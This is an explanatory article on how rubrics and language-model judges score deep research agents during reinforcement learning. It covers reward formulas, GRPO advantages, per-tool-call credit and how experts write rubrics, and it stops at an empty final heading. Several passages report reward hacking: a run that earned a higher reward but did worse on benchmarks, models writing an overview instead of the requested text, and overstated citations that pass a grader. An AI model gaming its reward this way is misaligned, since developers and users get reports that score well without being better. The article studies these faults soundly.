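# Rubrics and model judges as rewards for training deep research agents

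## Deep research agents and why they are graded by rubric

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web or the scientific literature over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it works on a request for 5 to 30 minutes and can draw on hundreds of online sources. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every attempt. A long report has no answer key to score it against. Many developers therefore use a rubric, a list of things that a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid, and have a second language model check the report against it.

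### From a question to a cited report

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) reproduce a run of an open agent that they trained. The agent was asked how narrow and broad approaches to reporting on corporate social responsibility (CSR, a company's social and environmental conduct) differ in scope and in the stakeholders they address. It begins by writing a plan to find definitions, find out who reads such reports, and then compare the published reporting standards. Its first search repeats the question almost word for word. The results include a sentence from an economics article, according to which the choice between narrow and broad depends on views about the intended scope and audience.

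The agent then lists what is still missing and searches for a standard on stakeholder engagement. A third search finds comparisons of two reporting frameworks, one meant for the wider public and one for investors. The agent notes that it has no paper defining the two terms directly, but writes the report anyway. The report opens with a short answer, then describes each approach in turn, using the frameworks as illustrations. Nearly every claim has a tag pointing to one of the extracts.

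The model being trained is called the policy, and one complete attempt, from the first search to the final report, is called a rollout. In this system, a rollout can include up to ten calls to three tools: a web search, a page reader and a search over scientific papers. On a benchmark of scientific literature questions, the agent averaged 4.3 calls and about 36 citations per answer, compared with about 80 citations for OpenAI's product.

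In the CSR report, the agent cites the economics article for the claim that a broad approach targets a broader audience. The extract supports only the weaker point that the choice depends on views about audience. Because the claim is plausible and the source is on topic, a grader who does not compare the two will probably accept the citation.

### Rewards computed from known answers

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several rollouts for the same task, a reward function scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable. The score is the algorithm's only information about quality, so training does nothing to remove faults that don't affect the score, and it reinforces faults that raise it. This is the point of the maxim "you get what you optimize for" in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training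 is the Future*, an interview with the two leads of OpenAI's product.

The safest reward is a verifiable one, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution, as in mathematics, or a test, as in code. For agents that search, the nearest equivalent is a question that takes several searches but has a short answer, such as a name, a date or a figure. Shao and colleagues note that developers trained most open deep research agents on questions of this kind. These questions are attractive because existing datasets supply them with their answers, and checking a response takes almost no effort.

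Even here the check can be crude. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists seven earlier projects that used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the agent's words that appear in the known answer) and recall (the share of the known answer's words that appear in the agent's). If the known answer is "Ottawa" and the agent writes "Canada's capital is Ottawa", precision is 1/4, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.4. The wrong answer "Canada's capital isn't Ottawa" also gets 0.4. In the same paper's experiments, feedback from a language model worked substantially better than F1 as a training reward.

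In Shao and colleagues' comparison on four long-answer benchmarks, skill at short questions transferred poorly to reports. Two agents trained on short questions, Search-R1-7B and ASearcher-7B, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 points, while Qwen3-8B, a general model with simple retrieval and no research training, averaged 36.5. These figures somewhat overstate the failure, because the open agents gave no citations, which one benchmark scores, and because some of the deficit comes from format. WebThinker-32B rose from 28.9 to 50.2 when it followed its developers' report-writing workflow, and its answers on one benchmark became almost fifty times as long. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger agent that also learned mainly from short questions, reached 50.0. DR Tulu, which was trained on long questions with rubrics, reached 65.6.

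When Shao and colleagues also left out the long-form worked examples that their model imitated before reinforcement learning, its performance dropped substantially on every long-form benchmark. Training transferred better from long questions to short ones. Reinforcement learning on long questions alone raised the average score on short ones by 3.3 points.

### What makes a report hard to score

Another good answer to the CSR question could omit the reporting standards and be organised around what securities law requires. It would share few words with the first, so comparing both with a reference answer would give one of them a lower score for no good reason. The question gives little indication of which approach is better or how much detail the reader wants.

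A report can also be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, it may be accurate but incomplete, or complete but badly sourced. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a table of smartphone statistics on twenty countries and a recommendation on where to launch a translation app. A grader could check the statistics one by one, but there is no answer key for the recommendation, which can be argued well or badly and depends on the statistics being right.

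To check whether a claim is true, or whether the cited page supports it, a grader often needs recent or obscure material that a language model does not have in memory. Without that material, the grader can assess little more than whether the report sounds right.

A rubric deals with these difficulties by splitting the judgement into a list of weighted criteria, fixed in advance for each task. Each criterion is a single checkable statement, with a positive weight if the report should satisfy it and a negative weight if it describes a fault. For the CSR question, one criterion might be that the report identifies investors and regulators as the main audience of narrow reporting, which two reports with different structures can both do. Another, with a negative weight, might be that the report attributes to a source something the source does not contain.

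The judge is the language model that decides whether a report meets a criterion; papers also call it a verifier or a grader. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge receives the original question, the report and one criterion, and returns a whole number from 0 to 4. Its instructions are to assess only that criterion and to give no credit for merely mentioning a related topic. For factual criteria, the judge also receives supporting evidence, so some of the research needed to check the report is done when the rubric is prepared. Shao and colleagues' judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward is a weighted average of such scores.

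### Rubrics compared with overall scores and preference models

A simpler method is to show the judge only the question and the answer and ask for a score out of ten. But the judge then has no fixed criteria, so it may grade different answers by different standards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on medical conversations in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with several different rewards and tested each version on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

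| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the reference answer. A judge with a reference and no rubric did about as well as a judge with a rubric and no reference. Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric variant is significantly better than the reference-based mark, but a gap of 0.3 points is weak evidence for that. The benchmark also scores answers by rubric, which may favour a model trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without that advantage, the relative gain over the plain overall mark was at most 7%.

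In all the rubric rows of the table, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single score, so the improvement comes from telling the judge what to look for rather than from adding up separate verdicts. None of these tasks involved searching.

The older alternative is a reward model trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict which one they would choose, and its prediction serves as the reward. This captures qualities that nobody has managed to write down, but it gives a single number with no reasons attached. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such models tend to rely on length, formatting and the annotators' habits, and that they need many comparisons.

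*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches on everyday instructions. A language model wrote a checklist of yes/no requirements for each instruction, a judge scored two candidate answers on every item, and training pushed the policy towards the better answer. The most informative comparison removes the checklist but keeps the judge and nearly the same prompt. On InFoBench, which tests instructions with several requirements, training with the checklist raised the policy's score from 78.1 to 84.1, while training without it lowered the score to 76.1. Policies trained with two well-regarded reward models scored 82.0 and 83.5 on InFoBench, but both reward models slightly lowered the average on IFEval, which tests exact formatting instructions. The checklist raised that average from 77.3 to 78.6.

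The title overstates the results. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, one of the reward models beat the checklist by a large margin. The checklist did best where success means meeting stated requirements. A research report has many such requirements, but it also needs qualities closer to what AlpacaEval measures, such as judgement about what to leave out.

A verifiable reward is formally a special case of a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues show that a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, checked by matching the answer to a key, is exactly the reward used for mathematics. Rubrics and verifiable rewards can also work together. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that a check of the final answer would miss because the answer happens to be right.

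### From fixed principles to rubrics for each task

The idea of rewarding a model for meeting written criteria predates deep research agents by a few years. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces it to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022 and in which the same list of natural-language principles, the constitution, guided a model's feedback on answers to every prompt. In 2024, Mu and colleagues introduced Rule Based Rewards, which builds rewards for safety training directly from short written rules.

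Principles of this sort are meant to apply to every answer, so they can require honesty but not that an answer on CSR reporting mention investors. Benchmark designers had begun to write criteria for individual questions to evaluate models, and in July 2025 papers by Viswanathan and colleagues and by Gunjal and colleagues used such criteria as training rewards. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a version with one generic list of criteria for all prompts, which included items such as "response is concise". This worked less well than question-specific rubrics, and they attributed the difference to generic criteria missing the requirements and typical errors of each prompt.

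### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI was using rubrics to train a research agent before either of those papers appeared. Its launch post of 2 February 2025 mentions only reinforcement learning on browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published three weeks later, adds that the training tasks ranged from ones with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics. A model that reasons step by step before answering graded the responses against those answers or rubrics. The training therefore combined verifiable and rubric rewards, but neither document states who wrote the rubrics, what share of the tasks had them, how the scores were combined or how often the grader agreed with experts.

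Google disclosed less when it released a new version of its agent to developers in December 2025. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes a model trained to reduce hallucinations and "maximize report quality", with reinforcement learning for multi-step search. It does not explain how Google measures report quality or whether a rubric is involved.

Research papers supply the missing detail for smaller models. Shao and colleagues released their code, data and rubrics, and report using GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained agents based on Tongyi DeepResearch with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, and used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to evaluate the finished agents. Most of what outsiders can check about rubric rewards comes from experiments like these. Only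 the companies can currently test whether their much larger agents show the same strengths and faults.

Relying on such a reward raises three questions: whether it tracks quality as an expert would see it, how an agent can raise its score without writing a better report, and how much expert time and computation it requires. Shao and colleagues found that one training run earned a higher reward than a run that began from a better-prepared model, but did much worse on outside benchmarks. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues saw models produce an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, and added a requirement to every checklist to discourage this. With 16 attempts per question and 7 to 20 criteria, as in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, a judge that checks each criterion separately must return between 112 and 320 verdicts before the policy can learn from that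 question.

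## How criterion scores become a reward and change the agent

The judge returns one score per criterion, but the training algorithm needs one number for the whole rollout. Most methods use a weighted sum of the scores, although Shan and Shao also list some that learn how to combine the scores or turn them into preferences between answers.

### Adding up a rubric

Shao and colleagues multiply each criterion's weight by the judge's score for it, add up the products and divide by the sum of the positive weights:

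reward = Σ (weight × score) ÷ Σ (positive weights)

This deduction formula therefore takes points off for each fault. A report that meets every positive criterion and avoids every fault gets 1, and a bad enough report can fall below 0.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault that a report avoids, and divide by the sum of all the weights with their minus signs removed:

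reward = [Σ (positive weight × score) + Σ (size of negative weight × (1 − score))] ÷ Σ (size of every weight)

This avoidance formula always gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rubric for the question about corporate social responsibility gives +5 for identifying the main audience of narrow reporting, +3 for comparing two published standards, +2 for explaining how the approaches differ in scope, and −4 for attributing a claim to a source that does not contain it. The policy writes four reports.

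| Report | Deduction formula | Avoidance formula | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meets +5 and +2 | 7/10 = 0.70 | 11/14 = 0.79 | 0.93 |
| B: meets all three, commits the fault | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 0.56 |
| C: meets nothing, commits no fault | 0/10 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 | −1.67 |
| D: meets only +5 | 5/10 = 0.50 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 0.19 |

The last column shows each rollout's advantage, as computed by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training algorithm in most of this work. GRPO compares the rollouts for a question only with each other. It subtracts the group's mean reward (0.45 under the deduction formula) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (0.27). Training then makes the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those in rollouts with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the advantage. To keep one batch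 from changing the policy too much, training stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by a set proportion, often 20%. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. The advantages are then 0.80, 0.48, −1.45 and 0.16, with the same order and signs.

Training still reinforces all of report B, including the sentence that attributes a claim to a source that does not contain it. The penalty only weakens the reinforcement. The fault would need a weight more negative than −6 to bring B below the group's average. Whether training discourages a fault therefore depends on both its weight and the quality of the other reports in the group.

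Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny score differences. If three reports score 0.50 and a fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, almost twice report A's. The difference of 0.01, which could easily be a judge's error, then affects the agent more than the real difference between A and the others.

### When the choice of formula matters

For a single rubric, the two formulas differ only by a shift and a scale. Write P for the sum of the positive weights and N for the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Then

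avoidance reward = (P × deduction reward + N) ÷ (P + N)

In the example, P is 10 and N is 4, so every avoidance reward is 0.71 times the deduction reward plus 0.29. Subtracting the mean removes the 0.29, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the 0.71. The advantages in the table are therefore the same under both formulas, even though report C, which earns and loses no points, gets a deduction reward of 0 and an avoidance reward of 0.29.

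Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages keep the scale of the rewards. Report A's advantage would be 0.25 under the deduction formula and 0.18 under the avoidance formula. Questions whose rubrics have heavy negative weights would then influence the policy less under the avoidance formula, for reasons unrelated to the questions themselves.

The formulas are identical if a rubric has no negative weights, which is quite common. All the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' own datasets are positive, and *DEEPRUBRIC* restricts weights to between 0 and 1. Such a rubric can still cover a fault by rewarding its absence, but then even an empty report earns points for avoiding the fault.

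### Criteria that teach nothing

Suppose the rubric also gave +2 for mentioning investors, and all four reports did so. Every report would gain two points, and every total would be out of 12 instead of 10. This again only shifts and scales the scores, so the advantages don't change. They also don't change if all four reports fail the criterion. GRPO learns only from differences within the group, so the judge's verdicts on that criterion cost money but don't affect the policy. If all the reports get the same total, the policy learns nothing from the question.

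Shao and colleagues therefore remove from their changing set of criteria any that give every rollout the same score, and prefer those whose scores vary most. A criterion that every rollout meets today may still be worth keeping, because it would start to matter if the policy stopped meeting it.

Graded scores are most useful on hard criteria that the policy rarely meets in full. Mahmoud and colleagues use binary verdicts, so if a criterion requires a report to name both investors and regulators, and each of four reports names at most one of them, all four get 0 and the policy learns nothing from it. A judge that scores from 0 to 4 can give 2 to the reports that name one group and 0 to those that name neither, so training favours the partial answers.

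The disadvantage is that the judge has more boundaries to get right. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, and in its judge prompt a 3 means minor omissions and a 2 means that at least one essential part is missing or weak. Two careful people could easily disagree about which applies. Shan and Shao describe binary checklists as easy to combine but coarse, and scales with a description for each level as a compromise between fine distinctions and consistent scoring. Shao and colleagues use a judge that picks from three levels without descriptions, and they leave the comparison of scales to future work.

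### Rewards for format, citations and searching

A rubric usually covers what the report contains. Developers also want the agent to format its output so a program can find the answer, to cite real sources and to search before writing, so they add separate rewards for these. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric 50% of the total reward, format and citations 20% each, and searching 10%. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric 70%, citations 15%, and format, searching and length 5% each.

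Shao and colleagues' format reward gives 0.5 for a marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one marked citation and 0.2 for at least one valid search query. Their search reward is the number of queries divided by three, capped at 1, so three useless searches score as high as three good ones.

The citation reward has two parts. The first, weighted 0.4, is the share of cited identifiers that match something the agent retrieved. For the second, weighted 0.6, a model splits the report into claims, and the judge scores each cited claim for support and relevance. Support is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited extracts back the claim fully, partly or not at all, and relevance is 1 or 0. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the overstated citation in the CSR report, a judge that detected the overstatement would give 0.5 for support and 1 for relevance, so the claim would score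 0.67. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

When the total has several parts, the choice of rubric formula can change the balance between content and citations, and so which report wins, even if the weights stay the same. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric a weight of 0.5 and citations a weight of 0.2. If report B from the earlier example had a citation score 0.2 higher than report A's, with everything else equal, B would gain 0.04 from its citations. Under the deduction formula, A leads by 0.10 on the rubric, which is worth 0.05, so A wins. Under the avoidance formula, A leads by only 0.07, which is worth 0.035, so B wins.

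The simpler rewards soon stop rising. Shao and colleagues report that their format reward reached its maximum early in training, after which it was the same for every rollout and gave the policy nothing more to learn from. They also switched off the citation reward after 650 steps, because it had levelled off and its many calls to the judge slowed training. In a test from that point to step 1,300, the run without it averaged 61.2 and the run with it 60.6, and they conclude that the rubric accounts for most of their improvement. But in the main run citation quality later declined, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. The test was probably too short to show how long an agent keeps citing well without a citation reward.

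### One score for a whole search

All of these rewards depend on the finished rollout, and GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the policy wrote in it, from the first search query to the last sentence. Shao and colleagues measured an average of 23 tool calls per question for Tongyi DeepResearch. If the report is good, training reinforces all of those calls, including the ones that found nothing. Training also discourages a search that found an excellent source if the agent then summarises the source badly.

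Over enough rollouts such mistakes tend to cancel out, because good searches lead to good reports more often than bad ones do. But each rollout of a research agent involves real searches and thousands of words, so running enough of them takes a lot of time and computation. There are shortcuts for questions with known answers. Zhu and colleagues cite IGPO, for example, which rewards a step for making the policy more likely to produce the correct answer, but this is not possible with a report.

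One alternative is to judge the work in stages. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to divide each rollout into planning, research, review and answer. The judge compares the rollouts for a question, writes criteria for each stage, and scores every stage separately. A stage's return is its own score plus a weighted share of the scores of later stages, so a plan gets some credit for the research it made possible. The method then standardizes each stage's returns across the question's rollouts, and every token in a stage receives the same resulting advantage.

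Li and colleagues report that this improved average performance over training on the answer alone. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that scoring the stages brings training closer to an ideal signal only if the information it adds outweighs the judge's errors. This condition isn't guaranteed to hold, since a plan can look sensible and lead nowhere. The method also gives every search in the research stage the same advantage, whether or not it found anything, so it is still coarse in the stage where a research agent does most of its work.

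### Crediting a tool call for what it finds

Dr.Credit, a method from Zhu and colleagues, uses the same rubric to score the final report and to assess what each individual tool call contributed towards meeting the rubric. The agent has two tools. Search returns links with short snippets, and Visit opens up to two of the linked pages and extracts the relevant passages.

For each criterion, Dr.Credit keeps a history of the evidence that the rollout has already found. All the histories start empty. When the agent visits a page, the judge takes one criterion at a time and reads the page together with that criterion's history. It gives one of three scores:

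- 0 if the page adds nothing for this criterion, either because it is irrelevant or because the history already contains the same information
- 0.2 for a new but partial or indirect clue
- 0.5 for new, direct evidence on a central part of the criterion

If the score is above zero, the judge writes one to three points that the page supports. These go into the history, so a later page that repeats them earns nothing. The credit for the visit is the sum of its scores over all criteria, capped at 1. The judge can see each criterion's weight, but the sum doesn't use it, so direct evidence for a minor criterion adds the same 0.5 as direct evidence for the most important one.

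A search earns credit in two ways. It receives the credit of every page it returned that the agent later visited. For results the agent never opened, a separate check determines whether the snippet itself contains a useful fact, and the search earns 0.1 for each criterion the snippet helps. This check doesn't use the histories, so a search can earn credit for something the agent already knows. The total for a search is also capped at 1.

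For example, an agent scored on the CSR rubric's three positive criteria runs a search that returns three links. The first page it visits names investors and regulators as the audience of narrow reporting (0.5) and gives a partial clue about scope (0.2), for a credit of 0.7. The second page describes one of the published standards (0.2) but earns nothing for repeating the point about investors. The agent never opens the third link, but its snippet contains a fact about scope (0.1). The search therefore gets 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. A further search returns nothing useful and gets 0.

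Dr.Credit standardizes these credits over all the tool calls in the group of rollouts and adds each result to the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage. Suppose the other rollouts earned the same credits, and the agent then wrote report D, which used only the evidence about the audience. Plain GRPO would give all four calls an advantage of 0.16 (Zhu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation). With Dr.Credit, the first search gets about 1.5, the two visits get 0.7 and −0.5, and the useless search gets −1.0. The report's tokens still get 0.16, because the credit for evidence applies only to tool calls.

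Training discourages the second visit, even though it found something new, because it found less than the average call. This gives the agent a reason to make fewer, more productive calls. The average number of turns did fall during training, from 13.2 in the first 40 steps to 7.8 in the last 40.

### Results and ablations

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,505 example rollouts, then trained it for 200 steps on 7,149 questions with rubrics from the DeepRubric dataset. For comparison, they trained a second agent with plain GRPO, using the same starting point, data, report reward and number of steps. All scores are out of 100.

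| Benchmark | Before RL | Plain GRPO | Dr.Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric, held-out questions | 59.3 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| ResearchQA, scholarly questions | 69.2 | 75.4 | 79.8 |
| DeepResearchBench, long reports | 40.3 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| ResearchRubrics, expert-written rubrics | 40.9 | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | 52.4 | 58.2 | 61.7 |

Plain GRPO gains 5.8 points, and adding credit for tool calls gains another 3.5. The improvement appears on all four benchmarks. The three outside benchmarks used different models as judges from the one used in training, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the training judge's peculiarities. But those judges were still language models, and a higher score from them doesn't show that an expert would prefer the report.

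The small agent also has a higher average than Claude Opus 4.8, a far larger general model, which scored 60.2 with the same two tools. That comparison leaves out the search systems that companies build around their own models. OpenAI's deep research product is level with Dr.Credit on ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench, but it scores 59.7 on the expert-written rubrics, while Dr.Credit scores 50.3. The OpenAI scores come from earlier papers.

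The ablations, in which Zhu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, are more informative about why it works. They reported some of these on only three benchmarks, leaving out ResearchRubrics. On those three, removing all credit for tool calls lowered scores by 3.5 points, and removing only the histories lowered them by 3.0. So credit added only about half a point without a memory of what the agent already knew, and nearly all of the benefit came from rewarding new evidence. When the researchers rescored finished rollouts using the histories, 21% of the top scores for plain GRPO's visits fell to zero, compared with 12% for Dr.Credit's.

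Credit for tool calls doesn't replace the report's score either. The average fell by 2.3 points when tool calls received only their own credit and no share of the report's advantage. An agent can collect evidence for every criterion, but in a form that doesn't help it write the report.

Crediting visits alone gave an average score of 59.7 across the four benchmarks. Passing that credit back to the searches that found the pages raised the average to 60.4, and adding credit for snippets raised it to 61.7. These gains are small, and each score comes from one report per question on as few as 100 questions. The ResearchRubrics score fell by 1.4 points when searches received credit for pages and rose by 3.1 when snippets were added, which looks at least partly like noise. Zhu and colleagues also tried giving every call a share of the credit for all later calls, discounted by 5% per turn. This lowered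 the average to 59.9, perhaps because it brings back the original problem of rewarding a call for the results of other calls.

The trained agent finds evidence sooner but doesn't find more of it. By the researchers' own measure, which uses the same kind of credit, it was ahead of plain GRPO for the first ten turns and slightly behind at twelve and fourteen. With a limit of eight turns, its reports scored 67.7 on the DeepRubric questions, while plain GRPO's best score at any limit was 66.4, with twelve turns.

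The extra judging came to about 29 tasks per rollout. But training took 64 hours instead of 75, because the rollouts became shorter and the judging ran while other rollouts were in progress. Those hours do not measure all the compute used, since the judge ran on separate machines.

Using one rubric for both purposes also makes its gaps matter more, because the agent learns from it where to look as well as what to write. With plain GRPO, a search for something the rubric's author overlooked can still benefit from a good final score. Dr.Credit gives that search zero credit and makes the agent less likely to repeat it, even if what it found would have changed the report's conclusion.

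## How experts write a rubric for a research task

An agent gets no reward for anything the rubric's author overlooked, so the author's method matters. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe how experts write rubrics, step by step, in *ProfBench*, a benchmark of 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. They recruited 38 people with a doctorate, an MBA or similar experience to write the questions and rubrics, and did not let them use language models at any stage.

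### From the question to a reviewed rubric

Each author had to think of a task they might give a junior colleague that would result in a report of several pages. One physicist chose a calculation about an atom with four long-lived states and one excited state. The answer is a 3 × 3 matrix describing how the atom's state has changed after someone varies the experiment's settings and returns them to their starting values.

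A reviewer found the mathematics precise but wanted the question to specify the order of the three basis states, how to treat an angle that repeats every 2π, and whether the answer must be one simplified matrix or may be a product of several. Without these details, two correct answers could look quite different. The physicist made the changes, and the reviewer approved the question.

The physicist then drafted the criteria. In ProfBench, each criterion has a written justification, a type (extraction of information, reasoning or style) and one of four levels of importance, from critical to additional. The reviewer thought the draft covered the whole calculation, but noticed that several criteria used symbols or results from earlier ones without explaining them. The physicist rewrote these criteria so that each made sense on its own, because ProfBench's judge sees only the answer and one criterion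 at a time, not the question or the rest of the rubric.

Finally, the physicist tried the rubric on answers from OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek's R1, giving a yes or no for every criterion with a short reason. The reviewer asked for small changes to these verdicts as well.

The finished rubrics contain 15 to 59 criteria each, with an average of 31. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of their high standards. It also means that experienced specialists often fail to write a usable criterion on the first attempt, and that without reviewers the project would have kept those drafts. The figure doesn't separate criteria that were wrong from criteria that, like the physicist's, were only unclear.

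Two more specialists regraded 1,127 answer-criterion pairs to check the verdicts. Agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement). This is good evidence that specialists can apply the finished criteria consistently. But a single author drafted each rubric, and the test did not measure whether another physicist would have chosen the same criteria or weights.

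### A published rubric on a legal question

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Xpertbench*, collecting 1,346 tasks from professionals in fields such as law, medicine, finance and teaching. A language model drafted each rubric from the question and the expert's own reference answer. An expert then reworked the draft, at least one other expert in the field reviewed it, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. The rubrics average 17 criteria each, or roughly 23,000 in total.

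In one of the sample tasks, the legal manager of a supply company in Guangxi, China, asks about two financing agreements. The company raised money from a bank against unpaid invoices, and the manager wants to know whether this was a loan or factoring, in which a company sells its invoices to a financier. The manager also asks whether a factoring agreement is valid if the financier wasn't qualified to offer factoring, and who would be liable under it. The rubric has 13 criteria, including these four, in paraphrase:

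| Criterion | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|
| Identifies the bank's agreement as a loan secured on invoices, not as factoring | Explicit |
| Cites Article 761 of the Civil Code for the definition of factoring | Evidence |
| Explains that legal practice is divided on whether a missing qualification makes a factoring agreement invalid | Implicit |
| Must not confuse pledging invoices with transferring them, and so mistake the loan for factoring | Negative |

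The manager didn't ask whether legal practice was divided, but a good lawyer would mention it because it affects how far the company can rely on the agreement. Experts put their sense of what matters into a rubric mainly through implicit requirements like this one.

Each of the 13 criteria is worth 7 points. XpertBench has no negative weights, so a blank answer would earn the points for the three "must not" criteria and score 23%. An answer that mistakes the loan for factoring fails both the explicit and the negative criterion in the table, so it loses 14 of the 91 points for one error.

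### Rubrics for everyday research questions

A typical ProfBench question runs to two or three paragraphs with several sub-questions. People who use a deep research product usually write less and leave more unsaid. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 101 prompts, with a median length of 68 words, using ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming sessions. The subjects include machine learning, history, business planning, consumer advice and creative writing.

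They labelled each prompt for the number of subjects it combines, the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another, and how much the user leaves open. Seventeen prompts leave at least three important factors open. In their example, a user wants to move into a career with strong future growth and asks what to consider.

One person proposed each prompt and its criteria, another revised them with the author, and a third independently checked the final version. No language model wrote any of the criteria. The work took more than 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 criteria, between 20 and 43 for each prompt. Sharma and colleagues use "experts" to mean people with a strong background in science or engineering who are skilled at designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they were familiar with but weren't specialists in every subject, so "expert-written" is a weaker claim here than in ProfBench.

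The criteria fall into six categories: explicit requirements, implicit requirements, synthesis of information, use of references, quality of communication, and following instructions about things like format. Most criteria belong to the first two. An implicit requirement might be that an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs, even if the user asked about neither. Synthesis criteria require a report on several studies to identify a common trend rather than just list the findings.

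Weights run from −5 to +5. Criteria with a weight of 4 or 5, positive or negative, are mandatory. A report is fundamentally flawed if it fails to meet a positive one, and harmful or invalid if it commits the fault a negative one describes. The rest are optional. Scoring follows the deduction formula, so a report can make up for a missed mandatory criterion by meeting two or three optional ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a sound report that lacks polish.

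A 2025 test of three commercial agents used both ternary and binary grading. A criterion that a report partly meets earns half its weight under ternary grading and counts as not met under binary grading.

| Agent | Ternary score | Binary score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 7,500 words |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 6,300 words |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 1,800 words |

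The ranking is the same under binary and ternary grading. Binary grading is stricter about merits but more lenient about faults. A report that partly commits a fault receives half the penalty under ternary grading and none under binary grading.

Implicit requirements and synthesis accounted for 45 to 50% of the failures, and Sharma and colleagues infer that the agents share basic limitations in their design. But a category with more criteria will tend to have a larger share of the failures, and implicit requirements are common in the rubrics, so the result doesn't show how likely an agent is to fail any one of them. Most of the implicit criteria that the agents failed were optional.

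### How wording changes agreement

Nine human graders also assessed all 303 reports. Sharma and colleagues compared their verdicts with the judge's using macro F1, which is the F1 score computed separately for each possible verdict and then averaged. HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics Gunjal and colleagues used to test their models, had already used this measure, and Wang and colleagues use it too. HealthBench may also have affected the models that later benchmarks compare. Wang and colleagues suspect that early experience with this kind of data helps explain why OpenAI's models do best on ProfBench for their price.

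Agreement on ResearchRubrics was between 0.72 and 0.76 with binary grading and between 0.53 and 0.57 with ternary grading. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative. A later version of the benchmark, *ResearchRubrics* in the testing toolkit EvalScope, uses binary scores. But much of the drop is to be expected with any third option, because random guessing would score 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

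The team also tested the wording of the criteria. Many criteria contain a few examples in brackets, such as studies or policies that a good report might mention. In one experiment, a language model deleted the examples and left everything else unchanged. In another, a model rewrote each criterion as a single sentence of about 100 words, with more detail, definitions and examples. The table gives the agreement between the judge and humans under binary grading.

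| Version of the criteria | Perplexity's reports | Gemini's reports | OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples deleted | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.709 |
| Original | 0.724 | 0.760 | 0.721 |
| Expanded by a model | 0.508 | 0.564 | 0.528 |

Examples help a little, by 1 to 3 points here and about 3 points under ternary grading. They show the judge what the rubric's author had in mind. They could also make the judge reject a good answer that isn't among them, so the judge's instructions state that the examples are correct but not exhaustive.

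The expanded criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that automatic expansion can't replace expert curation, but the experiment supports the narrower claim that this kind of rewriting changes what the criteria mean. The human graders had presumably worked from the original criteria, while the model was told to add any missing information when it rewrote them. A longer criterion may require more than the original did, so a report can meet one version and fail the other without any error by the judge. The experiment is weak evidence about rubrics that a model writes from the start.

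### What makes a criterion usable

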